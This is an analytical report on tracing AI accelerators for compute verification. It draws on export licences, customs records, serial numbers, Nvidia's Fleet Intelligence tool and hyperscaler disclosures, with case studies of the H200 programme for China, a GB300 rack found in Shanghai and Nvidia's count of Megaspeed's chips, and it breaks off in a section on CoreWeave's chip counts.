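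Until July 2026, an exporter needed a BIS licence to send H100s to an Amazon data centre in Abu Dhabi. BIS no longer requires a licence for shipments to approved buyers in the UAE, which include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI, UAE government agencies and two local companies, G42 and Core42. The local companies' approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). Licence files therefore no longer record new shipments to the buyers most likely to own large clusters in the UAE, and an investigator would have to ask those buyers or their suppliers directly.

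BIS took a better approach for the five countries it added in November. Chips for an American company's data centre in Malaysia need no licence, but the exporter must file a report by the first business day of the month after each transaction, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the reports include quantities and addresses, BIS will soon have a fuller record of American companies' chips in Malaysia than in Germany, where sellers file no such reports.

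According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November rule also requires a seller to obtain and keep records of the customer checks that a foreign data centre makes, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own any of its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the seller must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The seller holds these records, and BIS has them only if it has asked for them.

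### The H200 licences for China

Nvidia's H200 exports to China may be the best documented of any accelerator's, because the US government attached an unusual number of conditions to them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

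An applicant must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American users. Total shipments to China must stay below half the number shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers. Tang and Tran add that licensees must document downstream users and disclose anyone who will use the chips remotely. To prove that it has stayed within the limit on shipments to China, Nvidia has to count the H200s it has shipped to American users. It doesn't publish that figure, which would help anyone estimating the total.

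The easier review covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia must therefore bring H200s from Taiwan into the United States for independent laboratory tests, and pay the 25 per cent tariff, before sending them to China. For the earlier H20 licences, officials wanted at least 15 per cent of the revenue, but the government never wrote that into a regulation.

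Each H200 shipped this way should therefore have an export entry in Taiwan, an American import entry with a duty payment, a laboratory's test file, a licence naming the user, an American export filing and an import entry in Hong Kong or mainland China. The laboratory's file could be especially useful if it lists serial numbers, which would tie the other documents to individual chips. Even without serial numbers, officials could compare the number of chips tested with the number exported.

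BIS granted the first licences in February 2026, for small amounts and specific customers. By the end of April Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would allow any imports. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told a House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports". In August China began admitting some chips under its own import licences.

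Sales then grew quickly. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

Press reports and research estimates give several different numbers for this one programme:

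| What the number counts | H200s | Source |
|---|---|---|
| most that the half-share limit would allow | just under 1 million | researchers cited by Tang and Tran |
| approved for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent | over 400,000 | Reuters, cited by Cybernews |
| waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland | about 600,000 | Reuters, cited by Financial Express |
| obtained by each of several large internet companies | about 10,000 | Reuters, cited by Financial Express |
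| implied by $2.4 billion of sales at 2025 prices | 80,000–109,000 | calculated from Epoch AI's price range |

The last row is a maximum for that quarter, because the $2.4 billion may include weaker Hopper chips. That maximum is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong, which would be worth $13.2 billion to $18.0 billion at $22,000 to $30,000 each. Even if all of the $7.9 billion Nvidia recorded for China in the quarter to July had come from H200s, the two quarters would total only $10.3 billion. Nvidia may still have owned most of the chips in Hong Kong and recorded no sale, or the reported number may be too high.

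Customs and export records could show whether 600,000 H200s passed through the United States. If they did, customs would have collected roughly $3.3 billion to $4.5 billion in duty, assuming that importers declared values close to the sale price. The export filings would give the quantity shipped under each licence. The US government holds both sets of records and could work out the answer in a few days.

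"Exported to China" can also mean exported to Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. A chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has therefore reached its licensed destination, even though Chinese customs has not let it into the mainland and it may never go there. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, must stay outside the mainland. An investigator who assigned every licensed H200 to a mainland data centre would probably be wrong about most of them.

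The programme's weight in a baseline is small. The $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion that quarter.

### Files in other capitals

China's import licences may be the best records to compare with the American files, since officials in two rival governments have approved the same chips. Under an agreement, each government could list the H200s it had approved, by buyer and quantity, and inspectors could compare the two lists. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing tied some approvals to purchases of domestic chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. If so, the Chinese applications should also contain figures for the buyers' orders of Huawei and other Chinese accelerators, which no customs record would show.

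Taiwan requires export permits for what it calls strategic high-tech commodities, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted companies. Whether a server needs a permit depends on its classification and destination. The permit files could be very useful because many servers leave Taiwan for third countries without a US export filing.

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips, or moves them through the country in transit, to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance and obtain a permit. The permit files therefore cover goods in transit, which import statistics often leave out. They don't cover chips that arrive and stay, so they can't show how many accelerators Malaysia holds. They also wouldn't contain misdeclared servers like the 30 seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport.

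The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a November 2026 proposal that would go further. Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. If the government also makes them list the GPUs they already have, Malaysia could soon have a better inventory than most richer countries.

### Who can read them

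Section 1761(h) of the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts licence applications, the information in them and BIS's decisions from freedom-of-information requests, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. Companies reasonably worry that competitors could learn their customers and prices, but the rule also hides buyers' names even after the prices no longer matter.

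Congress has a separate right to the information. The chair or senior minority member of a committee responsible for the subject can request it, but committee members may not pass it on unless the full committee decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee used this route in October 2021 to release totals for about five months of licences. BIS had approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for suppliers to Huawei and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for suppliers to SMIC. The dollar figures are the amounts BIS authorised, and the suppliers may have shipped much less.

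Since August 2025 the Commerce Department has also had to report to Congress each year on licence applications involving certain restricted companies in arms-embargoed countries. A buyer like New Matrix, whose owners had links to a restricted firm, could be left out of these reports if it was not on a restricted list itself. Kessler's public description of the H200 programme to Congress was even vaguer, referring to "minimal exports" without giving a quantity.

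Foreign inspectors would have no right to these files. They could ask the Secretary of Commerce for a national-interest decision, and a treaty could oblige the United States to make one. It would be simpler to get the records from the companies, because the confidentiality rule binds only the government. Nvidia could hand over copies of its licences if its contracts with customers allowed it, and buyers could hand over the statements they signed. Inspectors would then have to check that no licence was missing, perhaps by asking BIS to confirm how many it had issued to each company without revealing their contents.

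## Tracing individual chips through serial numbers and sales files

Licence files and customs entries describe consignments, such as 500 servers bound for the Netherlands, so investigators need serial numbers to show that one of those servers later turned up in another country. Manufacturers put these numbers on chips, servers and racks to handle repairs and warranty claims. An investigator who finds one in a data centre can sometimes trace it through company files to the first buyer, but only if every company along the way recorded the number and is willing to look it up.

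### The numbers on a chip, a server and a rack

An Nvidia accelerator has several identifiers of its own, and the machine around it has more.

| Identifier | Who assigns it | Where to read it | What it links to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module serial number | Nvidia | printed label, software | Nvidia's shipping files, the server maker's build records |
| UUID, a long unique code | Nvidia | software | the operator's monitoring logs |
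| Device certificate | Nvidia | software, through a signed reply | Nvidia's verification service |
| Baseboard serial number | Nvidia | the server's management controller | the modules mounted on the board |
| Server serial number | server maker | printed label, management controller | sales, warranty and repair files |
| Rack serial number | server maker | printed label, delivery papers | the servers inside the rack |

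The module serial number is the most useful of these because it appears both on paper and in software. According to Nvidia's guide to finding it (2023), every Nvidia GPU has a visible label with the number and a bar code. An operator can also get the number with a short command in nvidia-smi, a tool that works with Nvidia's driver. Many servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance, that can list the GPUs. Nvidia gives instructions for Dell, HPE and Lenovo machines, but warns that some servers have no such controller and that some controllers cannot read a GPU's serial number.

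An inspector would have to open 500 servers to read the labels on the 4,000 chips in the invented Halden Cloud order. The software could list all the serial numbers in minutes, but Halden's staff would run the command and could edit the result. An inspector could compare the list with the labels in a few randomly chosen servers.

Some management controllers also report a module's production date, which can be as useful as its serial number. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* describes an April 2024 Reuters investigation, which found that Chinese entities had obtained restricted Nvidia chips from local resellers after the United States tightened its export controls in late 2023. Reuters could not establish whether the resellers had bought the equipment before the change. Production dates might have settled some of those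 cases, because a module made in 2024 cannot have been in a reseller's stock in 2023. An earlier date would prove much less, since someone could have smuggled an old chip after the controls were tightened.

The serial numbers in Nvidia's examples have 13 digits, and several begin with zeros. A spreadsheet that treats them as ordinary numbers will drop the zeros, so the same chip can look like two different chips in two companies' files. According to Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi, several GPUs on one board may share a board serial number, so counting distinct serial numbers could undercount the chips. Nvidia recommends using the UUID or the chip's position in the machine instead. The position doesn't help with tracing, because a replacement chip in the same slot has the same position. The UUID stays with the chip but isn't on the label, so packing lists are unlikely to include it.

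A device certificate is harder to fake than a serial number, which anyone can copy onto a new label. The chip has a secret key that only it holds, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. When a verifier sends a request, the chip signs its reply with the secret key, and the verifier checks the signature against Nvidia's own certificate.

### The files that join a number to a buyer

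Halden's purchase order would list a model, a quantity and a price, but no serial numbers, because the server maker had not yet built the servers. The first file to identify particular chips would be the packing list for the modules that Nvidia sent to the factory in Mexico. Nvidia could then say which 4,000 modules went to the server maker, but not that they were for Halden.

The factory's build records show which eight modules went into which server. After that, the paperwork usually identifies each server by its own serial number. The packing list for the Dutch warehouse would include 500 server serial numbers, which the warehouse would check on arrival. The invoice sent to Ireland might include them too, or only the model and the total. To trace a server in Sweden back to Nvidia's shipping file, an investigator would need the build records, which only the server maker has.

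Distributors commonly send manufacturers regular sales reports that show which reseller or customer bought each product, often with serial numbers, because manufacturers use the reports to calculate rebates. A server maker may therefore know which company bought from its distributor. Small resellers further down the chain rarely have a reporting arrangement, so the reports usually stop after one sale.

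Server makers keep warranty records after the sale. These link a serial number to a model and a start date, and sometimes to a registered owner. Some warranty databases have a public search page, which foreign inspectors could use from the first day of an agreement to check that declared serial numbers exist and belong to the right kind of machine. They could also look for numbers that two owners both declared.

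When a chip fails, the repair produces a newer record. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article on finding a failed GPU, explains how staff use a customer's nvidia-smi output together with a server log that lists the GPUs by slot. It notes that a UUID can identify the part but a serial number is easier to search for. Dell's repair file can therefore connect a chip, a server and a customer on a date years after the sale. The delivery address for the replacement is probably the most reliable address in the chain, because the owner wants the part to arrive.

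A lack of repair requests can also be informative. At the academic computing centre's replacement rate, given in the first section, Halden would replace about 18 of its 4,000 chips a year, and the chance of a year with no replacements would be practically zero. If a customer with thousands of chips never asks for a repair, the server maker has reason to ask where the machines are. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a stock of spare parts or a contract with another repair company.

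### Where the chain breaks

The server maker is the first weak point because only its build records connect the modules in Nvidia's files to the servers in Halden's. If it refuses to share those records or has lost them, an investigator can rebuild the connection by reading the module numbers from the running servers. This works only for servers the investigator can reach, so it doesn't help with the missing ones.

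Resale often breaks the trail, because each reseller's files normally name only its own supplier and customer. The trail ends at the first company that did not record serial numbers or no longer exists. A chip can also change owners without being sold, when one company buys another that owns a data centre. The serial numbers and address stay the same, but the name in the sales file is out of date.

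Repairs cause smaller errors that build up over time. After four years, Halden would have replaced about 72 modules. An investigator comparing the original shipping file with the chips on site would find 72 chips missing and 72 that Halden had apparently never bought. The investigator could match the two groups if the repair files recorded each old serial number with its replacement. A manufacturer might also repair a returned module and send it to a different customer, so one of Halden's old chips could legitimately turn up in Brazil. Staff sometimes move modules between servers as well, which makes the build records wrong even though no chip has left the building.

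Smugglers have also falsified serial labels, so a number on paper needs a physical or software check.

### A rack in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg used a Chinese loan document to trace a rack of Nvidia chips. According to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Bloomberg's report as carried by the Straits Times, the company Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan from Shanghai Innovation Bank. Its collateral included a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that requires a US licence to ship to China. The bank's filing gave the rack's serial number and placed it at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai.

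Reporters typed the number into a public warranty database, which returned the name of the manufacturer, Taiwan's Gigabyte Technology, and a model name that matched the 72-chip rack. Gigabyte at first declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack or when. On 30 November, three days after the report appeared, a spokesman said Gigabyte had traced the number to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. He did not name the customer, and the company said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai.

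Almost everything known about the rack comes from three records. The loan filing gave its location and user, the warranty database gave its maker and model, and Gigabyte's sales file gave the date and country of the first sale. The buyer's name and all the steps between Malaysia and Shanghai are still missing.

Governments could probably identify the buyer quickly. World Journal's *彭博追查Nvidia GB300流入中國 技嘉：流程合法合規* reports that Gigabyte obtained an export permit before shipping the rack, so the Taiwanese authorities should have an application that names the recipient, and Malaysian customs should have an import entry. As of 30 November, according to The Straits Times, Gigabyte had not heard from US officials or Taiwanese prosecutors about the case. Malaysia's trade minister responded by asking Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks, according to The Rakyat Post's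 *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), so the Malaysian government evidently did not already have a complete list.

Gigabyte described the rack as a sample unit. At the $43,400 a chip that Indosat paid for its GB200 racks, such a sample would be worth about $3.1 million. Companies sometimes record samples separately from ordinary sales, so an investigator who asked a server maker only for its invoices could miss one. Gigabyte also believed it had later sent the same customer small quantities of equipment. The serial numbers of that equipment would be the obvious ones to look for next.

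The loan was worth about $14 million, while 72 chips at the prices used earlier for customs data come to between $3.1 million and $4.9 million. The gap suggests that the rack was not the only collateral, though Shanghai Shuoyao may instead have paid far more than the legal price. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, had used up to $270 million in AI computing equipment to raise money. Much of it was listed at the same site. If it was all accelerator servers, it would amount to about 4,000 to 6,200 chips at the same prices. The records omit any equipment that the owners did not borrow against.

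Servers are harder to trace without serial numbers. Another company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed 32 servers with H200 chips at the same data centre in its filing. Their model names began with a Gigabyte prefix, but the documents gave no serial numbers, so Gigabyte could not look up the buyer. According to customs data, Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025, described as "storage chassis" but filed under the code for servers. At the recorded price of $264,108 each, it contained about 42 machines. That price is consistent with H200 servers, and some of the 32 may have been in the shipment, but the two records are not enough to confirm it.

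The evidence for the GB300 rack is also incomplete, because Bloomberg found the serial number in a document, not on a machine. Gigabyte confirmed that a rack with this number exists and went to Malaysia, but a dishonest borrower could have copied the number to get a larger loan. That seems unlikely, because the bank had good reason to check that its collateral was there. An inspector could settle the question by reading the serial numbers of the 72 modules and asking Gigabyte whether they match its build records. Lenders in the United States also describe their collateral in public filings.

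### Fleet Intelligence

Tracing the Shanghai rack depended on a bank happening to record a serial number. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could in principle provide such numbers continuously. The software, which monitors data-centre GPUs, is free. Nvidia announced it as optional in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small agent program on each server, which sends data on the chips' identity, condition and use to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent can read a server's settings but not change them, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

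Nvidia's documentation shows that the agent also reads the server's system UUID and machine ID, so the service can link GPUs to the server they are in, as a server maker's build records do. It would also show later changes that the build records miss, such as a replaced module.

Fleet Intelligence uses the device certificate to check the authenticity of newer chips. According to Nvidia, the agent collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and the GPU signs them. A separate Nvidia service compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or when the customer requests it. It is available for Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, but not for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Blackwell chips made up only about 2.5 million of the roughly 9.4 million Nvidia accelerators in Epoch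 AI's January 2026 table.

A pass shows that the chip is genuine but doesn't show where it is. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, a newly enrolled machine appears as "Unassigned" until the customer places it in a "compute zone", such as a data centre, state or country. If Halden's staff put a server in the wrong zone, the inventory would be wrong. The customer can download the inventory as a spreadsheet, but anyone can edit that file, so an inspector should not accept it without getting the same data from Nvidia.

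Nvidia has worked on a better check. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* recalls that the company had developed software that estimates a chip's location partly from network delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's signed reply 10 milliseconds after querying it, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,700 kilometres away, because the reply would take at least 37 milliseconds. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delays. The reply must be signed, because otherwise a nearby computer could answer in place of a chip in Shanghai.

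On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI clouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It had already required enrolment from Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking to become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to chips. Nvidia said it aimed to help combat "the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also said that it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, separately from the government's end-use checks.

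According to The Standard, the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their hardware for BIS audits. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the method auditors would use to confirm locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company had disclosed no penalties. Nvidia could probably enforce the rule anyway by refusing to supply cloud companies that did not comply. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs.

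Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million accelerators from all designers in Epoch AI's data, and about 1 per cent of the 9.4 million from Nvidia. Sales since then have lowered both shares. Nvidia's revenue from February to October 2026 was $293.6 billion. If two thirds of that came from accelerators at $43,000 each, Nvidia sold another 4.5 million, and Fleet Intelligence would cover about 0.7 per cent of the company's accelerators. In its May announcement, Nvidia also mentioned hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud, so the tool may cover fewer chips than Nvidia operates.

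The new rule could raise that number quickly, since a single customer the size of Megaspeed might roughly double it. But the rule does not apply to American cloud companies, which hold most of Nvidia's output, or to companies and governments that run chips for themselves. It also does not help with the A100, which Fleet Intelligence does not support.

In a baseline, it would mainly show when a declared chip stops reporting. If 72 chips in Malaysia stopped reporting on the same night, Nvidia could ask the owner about them the next day instead of waiting a year for a loan filing. The rack might also have lost power, or someone might have reinstalled its software, and only a visit could determine the cause. Chips that smugglers already hold would never appear in the system, because nobody would enrol them.

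### The Megaspeed count

Nvidia has also said that it can account for the chips of one customer, Megaspeed, without such software. Megaspeed, founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. On 29 October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that the company had studied Megaspeed's deployments of Nvidia GPUs and "counted every one". The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed broke export controls. IBTimes UK's *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'* (2026) reports that Megaspeed told the Associated Press its business was lawful and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate.

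The remarks that Tom's Hardware quotes give no number, date or list of sites, so outsiders cannot check the count. The expected count is also unclear, because at the earlier prices the value of Megaspeed's recorded imports would cover about 68,000 to 106,000 chips, while the contracts in its internal documents would cover 196,000 to 306,000. Nvidia would have needed a complete list of purchases to show that no chips were missing, and its own invoices would not provide one if Megaspeed bought through server makers.

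Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a unit of Gigabyte. Some of those machines evidently arrived after the ban. Nvidia could have recorded them only if the suppliers had reported the sales or its staff had found the machines on site.

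A count can also match the expected total when chips are missing. An owner who had sent 1,000 chips to China could borrow 1,000 from another company for the day of the inspection. In a separate case, US prosecutors allege that people associated with Supermicro used dummy server shells to pass inspections while the real machines went to China. Comparing serial numbers with the sales files would expose borrowed chips, and querying each server for a list of its GPUs would expose empty shells.

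Nvidia would need to check only a sample of the chips this way. If 1 per cent of Megaspeed's chips had gone, asking to see 300 picked at random from a complete sales list would very probably reveal at least one missing chip, by the sampling arithmetic in the first section. Matching the serial numbers of a few hundred chips would be better evidence than counting every chip without checking serial numbers.

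The date of the count matters too. In April 2026 the owner of a Malaysian data centre ended Megaspeed's contract and gave its 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud company. If the site was full and each chip needed 1.5 to 2 kilowatts including cooling, it held roughly 34,000 to 46,000 chips. Those chips would then have had to move or change owner, so a count made before April would no longer show where they are.

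Huang defended his statements before the Senate banking committee on 3 December, testifying that Nvidia had not believed, based on its investigations at the time, that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. He also said he believed that others were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren had argued that the count must be false because Megaspeed's chips were reportedly appearing in Shanghai, according to her opening statement in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

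Public evidence links Megaspeed to the Shanghai site but does not yet establish that Megaspeed itself sent Nvidia hardware there. Shanghai Shuoyao has described itself as one of Megaspeed's service providers, and in 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a rendering of the same project as its largest data centre, without naming the country. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed had sent the hardware, and Gigabyte would not say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

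The name of Gigabyte's Malaysian buyer would help settle the matter. If it was a Megaspeed company, Nvidia either missed the rack or counted it before it left. If the buyer had no connection to Megaspeed, the rack would not be evidence about the count. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest because it sold the chips and because Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. An independent inspector with Nvidia's shipping files and the server makers' build records could repeat the count.

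## Using the disclosures of cloud companies and other chip owners

Megaspeed is a private company, so outsiders have no published accounts to compare with Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips. Most of the biggest owners are listed companies that must report to investors, and their reports help show who ended up with the accelerators that Nvidia sold through server makers. Analysts call the five largest buyers, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, hyperscalers. None of them publishes a full list of its accelerators.

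### What hyperscalers publish

| Disclosure | What it contains | Who checks it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | money spent on buildings and equipment | auditors, for the annual figure; quarterly figures get a lighter review | the amount spent on chips |
| Lease notes | rent due in future years, including for buildings not yet in use | auditors, for the annual figures | addresses and contents |
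| Property table | floor area, owned and leased | no auditor | the machines inside |
| Energy and environmental reports | electricity and water use, sometimes by site | often an outside firm, for selected figures only | the share that AI chips use |
| Chip counts | an occasional number or purchase plan | nobody outside the company | often the model, the date or the location |

Property tables are the least useful disclosures for finding chips. Microsoft's table combines offices, data centres and other buildings into one total for the United States and another for all other countries. Amazon's puts data centres on the same line as warehouses, though a breakdown by division gives the floor area of its cloud business.

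Electricity use is a better guide, especially when a company reports it by site. Suppose a data centre used one terawatt-hour in a year, averaging 114 megawatts. Google's data centres used about 9 per cent more electricity in 2025 than the computing equipment inside them, so at that rate the equipment drew about 105 megawatts. Data centres typically run at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, according to Epoch AI, and an H100 with its share of the server and network needs about 1.5 kilowatts. The site could therefore hold 90,000 to 120,000 H100s if it ran nothing else. The range would fall by half if ordinary servers used half the electricity, but energy reports rarely give that split.

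Companies sometimes publish chip counts, but in units that are hard to check. Tesla told investors that at the end of September 2025 it had training capacity equal to 120,000 H100s, but did not explain how it converted its chips into H100s. Executives who mislead investors risk lawsuits, so these figures deserve some trust, but inspectors could not match them to the machines in a building.

### Why spending does not convert into chips

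In 2025, Microsoft's capital spending was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's about $72 billion. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. Amazon spent the most, but a large minority of that went to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. None of the five reports how much it spent on AI chips.

A company that leases its data centres can buy more chips with the same amount of money than one that builds them. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment: $26 billion for servers and networks, and $12 billion for land, construction and power. Oracle leases its buildings, and told investors that the "vast majority" of its spending was on equipment. If all of it was, Oracle's $35 billion bought as much equipment as $51 billion would have bought for a company that built its own data centres.

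Custom chips also complicate the comparison. Google spent about $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025, and several times that on the data centres around them. It could therefore outspend Meta by $18 billion and still buy less from Nvidia, as analysts think it did.

When a company rents chips, the spending on them appears in the owner's accounts. In March 2026 Meta signed a $21 billion commitment with CoreWeave, a specialised AI cloud, according to CoreWeave (2026). Dividing Meta's capital spending by a chip price would miss the chips it rents under that contract, and adding the contract's value to CoreWeave's capital spending would count them twice.

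### Dividing Nvidia's sales among owners

Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's total sales and divides them among the buyers, using Nvidia's remarks about its largest customers. Nvidia said that cloud providers accounted for roughly 45 per cent of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2024, and large cloud providers for about 50 per cent in most quarters of 2025. For the quarter to January 2026, it said that its top five cloud providers and hyperscalers accounted for "slightly over 50%".

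The last two figures are similar but cover different companies. Epoch AI counts Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle as "large cloud providers". It leaves out Meta, which is not a cloud provider, and adding it would bring the 2025 figure to almost 60 per cent. The hyperscalers' share therefore fell in the quarter to January 2026, and Nvidia said that its other customers had led the growth.

Epoch AI also has to assume that the percentages include chips bought through server makers. This is reasonable because Nvidia estimated in its accounts for the year to January 2026 that 76 per cent of the data-centre revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

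Epoch AI split the hyperscalers' share using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. Omdia estimated chips rather than revenue, so Epoch AI scaled its figures until the five companies together made up 45 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Microsoft, for example, had 485,000 of the five companies' 1,199,000 chips, or about 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue after scaling. Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of estimates and divided by 0.88, because data centres brought in about 88 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024.

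| Company | Chips bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of Nvidia's revenue, from Omdia | Share of Nvidia's revenue (Bloomberg) | Share of data-centre revenue, 2024 (Epoch AI) | Share of data-centre revenue, 2025 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18% | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 8.4% | 9.3% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.4% | 7.5% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 169,000 | 6.3% | 5.6% | 8% | 9% |
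| Oracle | 125,000 | 4.7% | none | 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI had no comparable analyst estimates for 2025, so it adjusted the 2024 shares until they roughly fitted Nvidia's statements. The four cloud companies' combined share had to rise by at least five percentage points to reach 50 per cent, and Epoch AI spread the increase over Amazon, Google and Oracle. It also raised Meta's share, because at 11 per cent the part of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, which is unlikely for a company building AI data centres so quickly. For the quarter to January 2026, it scaled down all five companies' shares until they added up to 53 per cent.

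The result is good enough to rank the buyers and give their rough size. At 13 per cent, Meta would have spent about $25 billion of its $72 billion on Nvidia's products. However, a second method, which worked forward from capital spending, gave lower shares than the table, at 11 per cent for Meta and 18 per cent for Microsoft. The four cloud companies' rounded shares for 2025 add up to only 46 or 47 per cent, a little under Nvidia's 50 per cent. Agreement with Nvidia's total is also weak evidence for any single company's share, because an error that made Amazon's too high could cancel one that made Google's too low.

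A final correction accounts for discounts. SemiAnalysis reported that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 per cent less for servers than specialised clouds do, so each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies:

chips per dollar, relative to average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market, about a half, and d is their discount. A 10 per cent discount gives a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so Microsoft's 21 per cent of revenue would correspond to about 22 per cent of the chips.

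### Two figures for Meta in 2024

A company's purchasing plan can differ widely from an outside estimate of what it bought. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year and to reach the equivalent of 600,000 by the end of it. Omdia estimates that Meta bought 224,000. The other 116,000 chips would need about 170 megawatts of power, enough for a large data centre.

Meta never confirmed whether it had met the plan. It may have bought fewer chips than planned, or extra Hoppers because Blackwell chips were late. Omdia's count may also be too low, since its total for Nvidia's 2024 sales is well below Epoch AI's and might cover only part of the year. Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 million Hoppers were sold that year, and applying its 11 per cent share for Meta gives about 300,000, which is between Meta's plan and Omdia's count. This seems the most reasonable figure, but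 the parties to an agreement would need Meta's receiving reports to settle it.

Press reports of single orders can mislead even more. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for a campus in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI calculates that 400,000 GPUs would cost about $20 billion, at less than $50,000 each. The $40 billion might cover a later expansion or the whole site. A simpler explanation may be that the order was for 400,000 GB200s, which contain two GPUs each and would cost about $40 billion in total. However, industry sources usually mean single GPUs when they give such counts.

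Epoch AI could still use Abilene to check Oracle's share. By September 2025 the site held about 100,000 Blackwells, or 250,000 H100e. A share of 7 to 8 per cent implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of the year, so about half of them would have gone to its largest project. That is plausible, but so are the proportions implied by a share of 5 or 10 per cent.

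There is less evidence about AMD's buyers. Omdia estimated that Meta made about half of the purchases of AMD's main 2024 accelerator and Microsoft about 30 per cent. Epoch AI treats both figures as high-end estimates, and puts Meta's share for 2025 at 30 to 60 per cent.

### CoreWeave's counts

Specialised AI clouds can be much easier to read than hyperscalers, because nearly everything they buy is for AI. CoreWeave, the largest, listed its shares in New York in 2025, and has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 such companies in the United States and Europe combined. Its prospectus gave both chips and power for three year-ends:

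| End of year | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|
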